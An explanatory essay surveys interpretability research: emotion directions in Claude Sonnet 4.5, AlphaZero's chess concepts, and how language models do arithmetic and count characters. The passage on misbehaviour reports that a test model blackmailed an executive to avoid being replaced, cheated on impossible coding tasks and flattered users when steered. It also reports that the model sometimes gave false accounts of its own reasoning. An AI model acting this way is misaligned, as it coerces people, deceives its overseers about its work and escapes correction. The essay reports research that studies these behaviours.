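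In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company released in 2025. They found a direction in the model's activations for each of 171 emotion words, then steered the model with some of these directions to see whether its behaviour changed.

### From stories to directions

The researchers first had Claude write about 205,000 one-paragraph stories, each with a character who feels a particular emotion. For each emotion, they asked for 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight that makes a traveller miss an important event. The stories had to convey the emotion without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms, for example through actions, dialogue, thoughts or physical sensations.

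The researchers then ran the stories through Claude and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get a direction for "afraid", they averaged the activations over all the "afraid" stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

A direction found in this way can still reflect things other than emotion. To reduce this problem, the researchers recorded Claude's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which they varied, enough to explain half the variance. They removed each of these directions *p* from the emotion direction *v*:

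*v* − (*v*·*p*)*p*

For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and *p* is (0, 1), the cleaned direction is (3, 0). The main findings also held without this step.

In one test of the directions, researchers gave the model a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants help getting more. When they changed the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers. Only one digit had changed, so the model wasn't just responding to emotional words.

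But the person in the message isn't terrified at either dose, so the direction seems to respond to danger whether or not anyone has noticed it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) asks whether directions like these track emotions or the situations that go with them. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret them as broad concepts that cover both. That interpretation fits this example better than reading "terrified" narrowly as a state someone is in.

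### Pleasantness and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). Excitement and serenity are both pleasant, but excitement is higher in arousal. Likewise, terror is higher in arousal than gloom, though both are unpleasant.

Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see whether Claude's emotion directions had a similar layout. This method finds the axis along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular axis that accounts for the most remaining variance. It uses no information about valence or arousal. The first axis ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones.

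Across 45 of the same emotions, the first of these axes correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the second with human ratings of arousal at 0.66. Together, the axes explained only about 41% of the variance among the directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes one emotion from another in Claude.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the result particularly surprising. They expected that simple word embeddings (static word vectors like GloVe) might show a similar structure. Hollowell (2026) tested this with Google's Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell had Claude write new stories, then compared directions from a later layer of Gemma with directions made by averaging the stories' word embeddings.

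van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis with two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used only nine stories per emotion from each of the two models, and a different set of human ratings. The table shows how closely the first axis matched pleasantness and the second matched arousal. For the two smaller models, it gives the best result from any layer.

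| Model | Author of the stories | Pleasantness | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, word embeddings only | Claude | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The remark about word embeddings was partly right. The embeddings already contain a good deal of information about pleasantness, and they place "afraid" very close to "scared". They did much worse on arousal, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to build that dimension itself. But the test compared arousal only with the second axis. In Gemma's early layers, arousal matched the first or third axis better, so the embeddings may contain more information about it than the 0.18 result suggests.

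Arousal is also the less reliable result in the full networks. In Gemma 2 27B, it lined up with the second axis only in later layers and when Hollowell analysed all 171 emotions together, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, both models matched human arousal ratings much better with Gemma's stories than with Apertus's. The weak results may therefore be partly due to stories that didn't clearly distinguish calm emotions from intense ones.

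Gemma 2 27B is a base model, trained to predict text but not to be an assistant. The layout therefore doesn't depend on teaching a model to act like a helpful character with feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues think the layout probably comes from human writing, which reflects how people's emotions are organised.

### Emotions in comments written by people

All these studies used stories written by language models, which may describe emotions in a more stereotyped way than people do. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) avoided this problem by using people's Reddit comments. Choi and Weber worked independently of the Claude study, at about the same time.

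Choi and Weber asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B to choose the emotion in each comment from a list. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart from the model's activations, and used its accuracy as the distance between them. If the classifiers easily separated anger from joy but confused it with annoyance, for example, anger would be far from joy and close to annoyance. They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions.

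The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of LLaMA's 80. They were roughly V-shaped, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. People's ratings have a similar shape, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal.

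The models chose the right emotion for only 14% to 21% of the comments, and Choi and Weber built the maps using only the comments the models classified correctly. The maps may therefore describe only the clearest cases.

Choi and Weber also made a map from electrical recordings of brain activity in 123 people watching emotional video clips. This map was V-shaped too, but they caution that this is not evidence that people and models encode emotions in the same way. The comparison covered only nine emotion categories and one dataset.

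### Changing what Claude prefers

The steering experiments are more important than the maps, because they test whether the emotion directions affect what Claude does.

In the first experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

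Activities with higher scores activated the "blissful" direction more (r = 0.71) and the "hostile" direction less (r = −0.74). These correlations could be a side effect of what Claude had learned about the activities, so the researchers steered the model while it processed half of them but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303.

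On the standard Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that is *D* points ahead of another is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

If Claude had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, a gain of 212 points for the steered activity would make Claude choose it about 77% of the time, and a loss of 303 points would make Claude choose it about 15% of the time. The researchers tested 35 emotions, and the size and direction of each one's effect closely followed its original correlation with Claude's preferences (r = 0.85).

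These results show that the directions can influence Claude's choices, but not that Claude chooses as a person in a blissful mood would. The researchers steered the model while it was reading about activities, so the effect may have been more like adding the word "blissful" to the descriptions of those activities. A person might also prefer an activity with a nicer description without feeling blissful while choosing.

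### Effects on misbehaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in tests of harmful or dishonest behaviour. In one, the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that the scenario was a test and so did not attempt blackmail.

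Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it away from "calm" by the same amount raised it to 66%. Steering it equally far away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced the rate to zero.

The "desperate" direction had a similar effect on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed it and about 70% when they strengthened it. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, while suppressing them made it harsher.

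Valence alone can't explain the effects, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Some effects are also specific to the emotion. When steered strongly towards "angry", the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" made it blackmail more often and express fewer moral reservations.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and driven by representations of emotion concepts. It seems human for desperation to lead to cheating and for rage to spoil a plan, but the researchers didn't give people the same tests, so we are judging the likeness by how we expect people would behave.

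Steering might also work simply by making certain words more likely. According to Choi and Weber, Sun and colleagues proposed this to explain why steering changes how often models refuse requests. Words typical of refusals tend to be unpleasant and low in arousal, so steering towards those qualities makes a refusal more likely. This doesn't easily explain why Claude cheated more under "desperate" steering even when its reasoning stayed calm and methodical, with no visible emotional language.

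Choi and Weber's own steering experiment was less convincing. They steered LLaMA-3-70B towards joy or anger while it wrote single sentences, and three people rated the results from 1 to 10. The joyful sentences averaged 7.3 for pleasantness and the angry ones 1.1, but the angry ones scored 2.4 for coherence, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. The steering clearly affected the output, but the angry sentences were more like garbled swearing than something an angry person would write.

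### Whose emotion the model represents

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion directions followed whichever emotion was most relevant to the text the model was processing or about to write. They did not find a lasting emotional state in its activity. A person who gets terrible news in the morning, by contrast, is usually still sad in the afternoon, even while reading something cheerful.

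During a user's message to Claude, for example, the directions mostly reflected the user's emotion, but once Claude's turn began, they mostly reflected the emotion of the reply. Activity at the marker that opens Claude's turn correlated with the emotion of the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message.

Claude also had two largely separate sets of directions, one for the emotion of whoever was speaking and one for the emotion of the other speaker. Neither set was specific to Claude's own character, since the model used the same directions for the user, the assistant and invented people. A person can also understand other people's emotions, but experiences only their own firsthand.

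The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a character had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else, then trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions it was. The probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of their dialogues, a common problem with probes.

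Claude can still respond consistently because a transformer can look back over everything in its context. In one test, the model read about two people who felt different emotions. When the text later referred to the first person, the direction for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. Claude can therefore recover each person's emotion when it becomes relevant, without keeping it active in between.

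Emotion can carry over for short stretches. In another test, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. During the identical description, the "happy" direction remained more active in the later layers for the happy couple. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that it may be a mistake to expect a lasting state from a system that can look things up in this way. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what Claude will do, but the lack of a lasting state is still a real difference from people, whose moods affect how they respond to things unrelated to the original cause.

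### Theories that tie emotion to the body

In the 1880s, the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. On this theory, we are afraid because we tremble. Claude could then have a detailed concept of fear without being afraid, because it has no body to tremble. The study doesn't contradict this, because it examined what Claude's emotion concepts do, not whether Claude has emotions.

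The steering results are harder to reconcile with the idea that emotions can guide decisions only through the body. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio hypothesized that bodily signals help people choose, for example when a sinking feeling warns them off a bad option. Claude has no bodily signals, yet its representations of emotion influence its choices. A defender of the bodily view could reply that Claude learned these patterns from people whose decisions did depend on their bodies.

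Some evidence suggests that bodily experience reaches models through text. When Hollowell searched ordinary documents for the passages that most strongly activated 16 fear-related directions in Gemma, many of the directions responded to the same bodily words, and Hollowell compares them to "a single racing-heart detector". But the directions came from stories whose instructions asked for physical sensations, so the method may have caused this shared response. Researchers could check this by extracting the directions again from stories that don't mention the body.

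Knowing that fear goes with a racing heart is different from feeling your heart race. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) suggests that sensations from inside the body are especially hard to acquire from language. Text can teach a model that people feel longing inside the body, as the study of Mandarin words found, but it may not convey how longing feels.

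Even in people, what they feel in their bodies during an emotion seems to depend partly on learned concepts. *A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025) reviews studies in which people mark where in the body they feel each emotion. People who are more sensitive to their internal signals report more vivid and distinct patterns, which suggests that the patterns partly reflect real signals. But people also report feeling some emotions in the body when there is no clear physiological change. The review concludes that people interpret their bodies through what they have learned about emotions.

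The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain makes an emotion by using learned emotion concepts to interpret the body's signals. Sofroniew and colleagues say that what Claude learned from text is reminiscent of this theory in some respects. If the theory is right, a language model could have many of these concepts but would lack the bodily signals that people interpret with them.

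Some emotion researchers don't think emotion requires a body. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say that the lack of physiological arousal, or even of conscious feeling, does not rule out emotion. They look instead for two functions, interpreting a situation flexibly and reorganising how the whole system responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these changes last for a while.

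Goldenberg and Gross think that Claude partly meets the first condition. On the second condition, they argue that its emotion directions change what it writes but don't reorganise how it processes information. They also point out that the same emotion produces varied patterns of activity in human brains. A consistent "fear" direction therefore seems to them more like a learned concept than an emotion.

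The argument from consistency is weak, because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over 1,200 stories for each emotion, and an average gives a single direction however much the stories vary. The argument about reorganisation is stronger, but it hasn't been tested properly. A transformer performs the same operations on every token, but how much it attends to each earlier word depends on its activations. Researchers could check whether steering towards "afraid" makes Claude attend more to threats, and whether the effect continues after the steering stops.

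Even a positive result would leave open whether the model feels anything. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything". A system that had learned to predict what frightened people say and do would need some representation of fear whether or not it felt any. These results could therefore be accepted both by someone who thinks the right functions are enough for feeling and by an enactivist who thinks nothing can matter to a system that doesn't have to keep itself alive.

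## Representations that are not human, and what they mean for interpretability

Claude learned its emotion concepts from human writing, but AlphaZero, a chess program built by DeepMind, became stronger than any human player without training on human games. If its representations resemble a human player's, the resemblance can't come from those games.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself. Training then shifts the network's outputs towards the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. People supplied the rules and the learning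 method, but no examples of good play.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 concepts of their own. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new positions.

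The probes recovered many of the concepts from the trained network, though rarely perfectly. In a preprint of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that the probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of the variance after ten layers. For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board position and on the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to extract.

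The researchers also tested how AlphaZero values the pieces, using only the network's prediction *v* of the result:

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₅*d*₅ + *b*)

Each *d* is the player's advantage in one type of piece, such as one extra rook. Dividing each weight *w* by the weight for pawns gives the piece's value in pawns. After about 128,000 of the million training steps, these values were close to the ones taught to beginners, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. The rules of chess don't include these values, so people and AlphaZero both had to learn them from playing.

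AlphaZero learned the value of pieces first, and mobility and king safety later. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, saw a similar order in games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training.

But AlphaZero did not learn everything as people did. Early recorded human games nearly all began with the same move, and players later tried more alternatives. AlphaZero at first gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, then came to favor fewer of them. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where *H* bits is equivalent to 2^*H* equally likely moves. The variety in human games rose from the equivalent of about 1.3 moves to 3.7, while AlphaZero's fell from 20 to about 7. The comparison is uneven, because the human records come mostly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's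 include its games as a beginner.

AlphaZero also learned different move preferences when the researchers retrained it from new random weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the remaining runs strongly favoured the second reply. The task therefore does not determine some of the model's preferences, even without any human influence on the training games.

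### What self-play can separate

A language model's human concepts could come from the world or from the people who wrote about it. But AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so its piece values must come from the rules, the goal of winning and the way it learns. This supports the idea behind the convergence hypotheses, that a shared problem can lead different learners to similar representations.

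The experiment shows that a network can learn these concepts without human examples, but not how much difference such examples would make. Researchers could measure that by training two copies of the same network, one on human games and one through self-play, and comparing them.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case because people and AlphaZero play by the same rules and both try to win. Learners need not share a goal when they learn about roses. A person may want to smell a rose, sell it or avoid its thorns, and these aims make different properties important. A player's body also has little bearing on what a queen is worth, so we can't learn from AlphaZero whether a model without a body would arrive at human concepts of pain or hunger.

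### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only the concepts they had thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve things the program had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that was more active along the chosen continuation:

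minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ at each step *t*

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and worse continuations. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in *v*, favours directions that use few of the network's units. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. They did not have to specify beforehand what *v* might mean.

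This produced many directions, some of them useless or already familiar to people. The researchers filtered them in two stages:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested whether it then chose the right moves in others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
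- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed a further 27.1%.

The second filter measures what appears in human games, not what people know. A concept could pass if grandmasters understood it but rarely had a chance to use it.

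Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't name or describe the concepts to them, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
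|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because gains in whole puzzles that fit this pattern would have a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would still be more than twice that.

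The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. Studying AlphaZero's moves may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same test. The researchers did make this comparison with a neural network as the student, and examples of the concept helped it more than random positions did.

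In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position enough for White to give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and two of the four after studying.

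Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs mainly in when it applies such ideas and how it combines them, and that it places less emphasis on the value of pieces. The concepts they taught may therefore be unfamiliar combinations of ideas that players already know. The researchers selected concepts that could be taught to another network, so concepts that are harder to relate to human ones would be less likely to be included.

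### Adding 36 and 59

Language models learn from human text, but they can solve problems in ways the text doesn't describe. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds two numbers without writing out the steps. At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 from right to left. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95.

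Claude uses two routes at the same time. One estimates the size of the sum and the other works out its last digit exactly:

1. The first route might narrow the answer to somewhere between 88 and 97. (This range is only an illustration.)
2. The second route uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5.
3. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

The estimate replaces the step of carrying the one. If the model picks the number closest to its estimate that has the correct last digit, the estimate only needs to be within five of the right answer. An estimate of 101, for example, would give 105 instead of 95. If Claude combines the routes this way, a bad estimate should often produce an answer that is wrong by exactly ten, which researchers could check on harder sums.

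A person could also add like this, and both parts are easy to understand. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic inside the network. GPT-4's "Most I've seen", in its explanation of the colours of manuals, may have a similar origin.

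Claude's descriptions of its reasoning are sometimes accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. A reader could find all three explanations equally plausible, so researchers have to check a model's account against its activations.

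### Counting characters without seeing the page

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has to work out when a line is nearly full in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or computer code. People can usually see this, but the model receives each token only as a number from a list, which doesn't directly show how many letters the token has or where it would appear on a page.

Suppose each line can hold 40 characters and the current one has 35. The word "rose" would fit, since it needs five characters, including the space before it. "Garden" needs seven, so the line must break before it. To predict the break, the model needs the length of each token, the number of characters already on the line, the width of the line and the length of the next word.

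*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how a language model predicts line breaks. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position along a curve in its activation space. Its attention heads, which move information between tokens, then "twist" the curve as part of predicting the break.

When the researchers split the activations into sparse features, they found a family of features that divides the curve into sections. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each feature is strongest at one character count and weakens by 0.1 for every character away from it.

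| Characters so far | "Near 20" | "Near 30" | "Near 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

No feature stands for 23, but two of them together give the count: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23. As the count rises, the activations move from (1, 0, 0) towards (0, 1, 0), then turn towards (0, 0, 1). Because this path bends, a weighted sum of the activations can be highest in the middle, so the network can easily detect that a line of text has about 30 characters. If the path were straight, a weighted sum could only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same as the count rose.

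Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular place. As a rat crosses a room, some place cells become quiet and others become active. The model's active features change in a similar way as it moves along a line of text. DAIR.AI's summary of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* also mentions boundary cells, which respond when an animal is near an edge such as a wall.

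The rat and the model encode position in similar ways, although the rat has a body that moves through a room and the model has only a sequence of tokens. Overlapping detectors are a practical way to represent many kinds of continuous quantity, so an animal and a model could both develop them without sharing anything else about how they experience space. The model's representation here resembles a rat's place cells more than a person's view of the margin.

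The mechanism may not extend to every kind of counting. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested two Gemma models and one Qwen model on four similar tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. They found simple curves with place-cell-like features when the model could compute the quantity from the tokens themselves. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure. The Qwen model's representations were also much more twisted than those of the Gemma models.

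### What a familiar name can hide

Researchers can explain what happens inside a model much more easily when it uses concepts that people share. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This confirmed that the model used the state as an intermediate step, which the researchers could name because people also group cities by state.

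Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It replaces part of the model with a more interpretable approximation, and assigns whatever the approximation misses to "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. In the other three quarters, the model may have used unfamiliar concepts, or the tools may have failed to capture familiar ones.

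Linear probes can also miss information, because each one measures activity along one direction and ignores everything at right angles to it. If a probe for king safety reads only the first of two numbers, it gives the same score to the activations (3, 4) and (3, −10), however important the second number is to the next move. Probes may have missed information in AlphaZero this way. Their accuracy usually stopped improving about halfway through the network, so the later layers were probably either choosing moves or computing things the researchers hadn't probed for. When McGrath and colleagues used a method that splits activations into patterns without human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns it found in those layers.

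A failed probe also doesn't show that a model's concepts are alien. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level, without search. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were 70% to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's later representations become "increasingly alien". But the network may have used the human concepts to choose a move and no longer needed them, or it may have encoded them in a way that the probes couldn't read. McGrath and colleagues consider both explanations for a similar drop in AlphaZero.

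A probe can be accurate even if the network represents something different from what the probe was trained to predict. The probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's network was usually accurate, but its largest errors, which McGrath and colleagues examined, suggest that the two systems evaluate some positions differently. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network probably has to look slightly ahead, whereas Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search. Similarly, labelling a direction in a model "terrified" can mislead if the direction also responds to dangers that nobody in the text has noticed.

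Researchers can reduce these problems by starting with the model's own activity instead of a list of human concepts. Sparse autoencoders do this, and so does Schut and colleagues' comparison of good and bad continuations. But people usually still have to name what these methods find, and they tend to choose familiar names. Someone who examined the character-counting features one at a time might label them "short line" and "medium line" without noticing that they form a single curve.

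The grandmaster experiment suggests a way to test whether people understand a feature they can't yet put into words. Researchers could show a person some inputs that strongly activate an unexplained feature, along with what the model did when the researchers strengthened or suppressed it. If the person could then predict the effect of those changes on new inputs better than someone who had studied unrelated examples, they would have learned something about the feature.

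## The enactivist argument that a living body is necessary

Many enactivists hold that a mind is the activity by which a living being keeps itself alive. A language model isn't alive, so in their view it could match people in every experiment so far and still understand nothing. Critics of language models often combine this argument with two weaker claims about bodies, but the three have different implications.

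| Claim | What a system would need | Implication for models |
|---|---|---|
| Words need a connection to the world | Contact with some of the things that words refer to | A model trained only on text can't know what its words are about, but pictures or interaction could help |
| Understanding re-uses the senses and movement | Senses and a way of moving | Models should be worst at touch, movement and other bodily experience, however much text they read |
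| A mind is a living being's activity | A body that has to keep itself alive | No test score is enough, because a model could talk just as people do without anything mattering to it |

A robot with a camera and an arm could see a rose and pick it, but it still would not be alive.

### Connecting words to the world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more words. Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to the ability to recognise things through the senses, then use those words to define the rest. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". People can therefore learn most words without experiencing what each one refers to, but a model trained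 only on text seems to have no words connected to the senses to start from.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, though it has never seen anything they talk about. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Its small talk fools A, and so does its praise for A's plan for a coconut catapult. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

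The octopus succeeds at small talk partly because A finds meaning in its replies. People do this readily. The enactivists Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, cite a study in which users of automated insulin systems spoke on behalf of their devices, even though the devices don't resemble people.

The bear example is a poor test of whether a system understands, because more text was enough to fix the failure. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request for help and got useless replies, but a current chatbot would easily suggest something to do with the sticks. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a chatbot has learned from a huge amount of writing about bears, sticks and weapons.

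Their main argument doesn't depend on the bear. They treat meaning as a relation *M* between expressions *E* and the intentions *I* that speakers use them to communicate:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

A text model is trained only on the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that such a system has "apriori no way to learn meaning" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2024).

Expressions can be good evidence of the intentions that go with them, though they don't logically determine those intentions on their own. People write about cracking coconuts and peeling mangoes, so a model that confused the two words would predict text badly. The studies of colour words likewise found that text conveys much of how colours relate to one another. This evidence doesn't yet explain how the word "coconut" could refer to actual coconuts when the model has only processed text.

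In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding" and argue that only reference matters for this problem. They explain reference using theories that base it on information and function. A heart makes noise as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump, because that is why hearts evolved. Similarly, an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and the system has kept the state because it carries that information.

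Suppose a model has a state that tracks which plants are poisonous. During preference training, people reward accurate answers about poisonous plants, which helps preserve the state. The state's function then concerns the plants as well as the words. Mollo and Millière argue that ordinary text prediction can sometimes give a state this kind of function too. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes what may be an example, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. The network developed states that tracked the positions of the pieces, and changing those states changed the moves it predicted.

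Mollo and Millière reject the assumption that a system must have senses or a body for its states to refer to the world. An enactivist could reply that the poison-tracking state gets its function from what developers want, so the reference belongs to the developers. But human brains got their functions from evolution, which we didn't choose either, so where a function came from seems a weak reason to deny reference. Even if Mollo and Millière are right, a model could refer to roses without knowing how they smell or having any reason to care about them.

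### Re-using the senses

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou is a leading proponent of embodied simulation, the idea that people understand a concept by partly re-creating the experiences they learned it from. This idea implies that text can describe those experiences but can't give a model the sensory and motor systems needed to re-create them.

In a 2002 experiment, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to move a hand towards or away from their bodies to indicate whether a sentence made sense. People responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved towards themselves after reading "open the drawer". The researchers concluded that understanding the sentence involved preparing the action. But a large replication across many laboratories, which Glenberg and Kaschak co-wrote and published in 2022, did not find the effect.

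The evidence from language models is no clearer. Older models were worst at rating how strongly words relate to the senses and movement, as embodied simulation predicts, but newer ones have closed most of the gap for the senses. Barsalou and colleagues also proposed in 2008 that people often answer quickly from associations between words and simulate an experience only when they need to. If so, people may rate words without embodied simulation, and a model's success at the same task is weak evidence about whether understanding requires it.

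### What a living body is supposed to add

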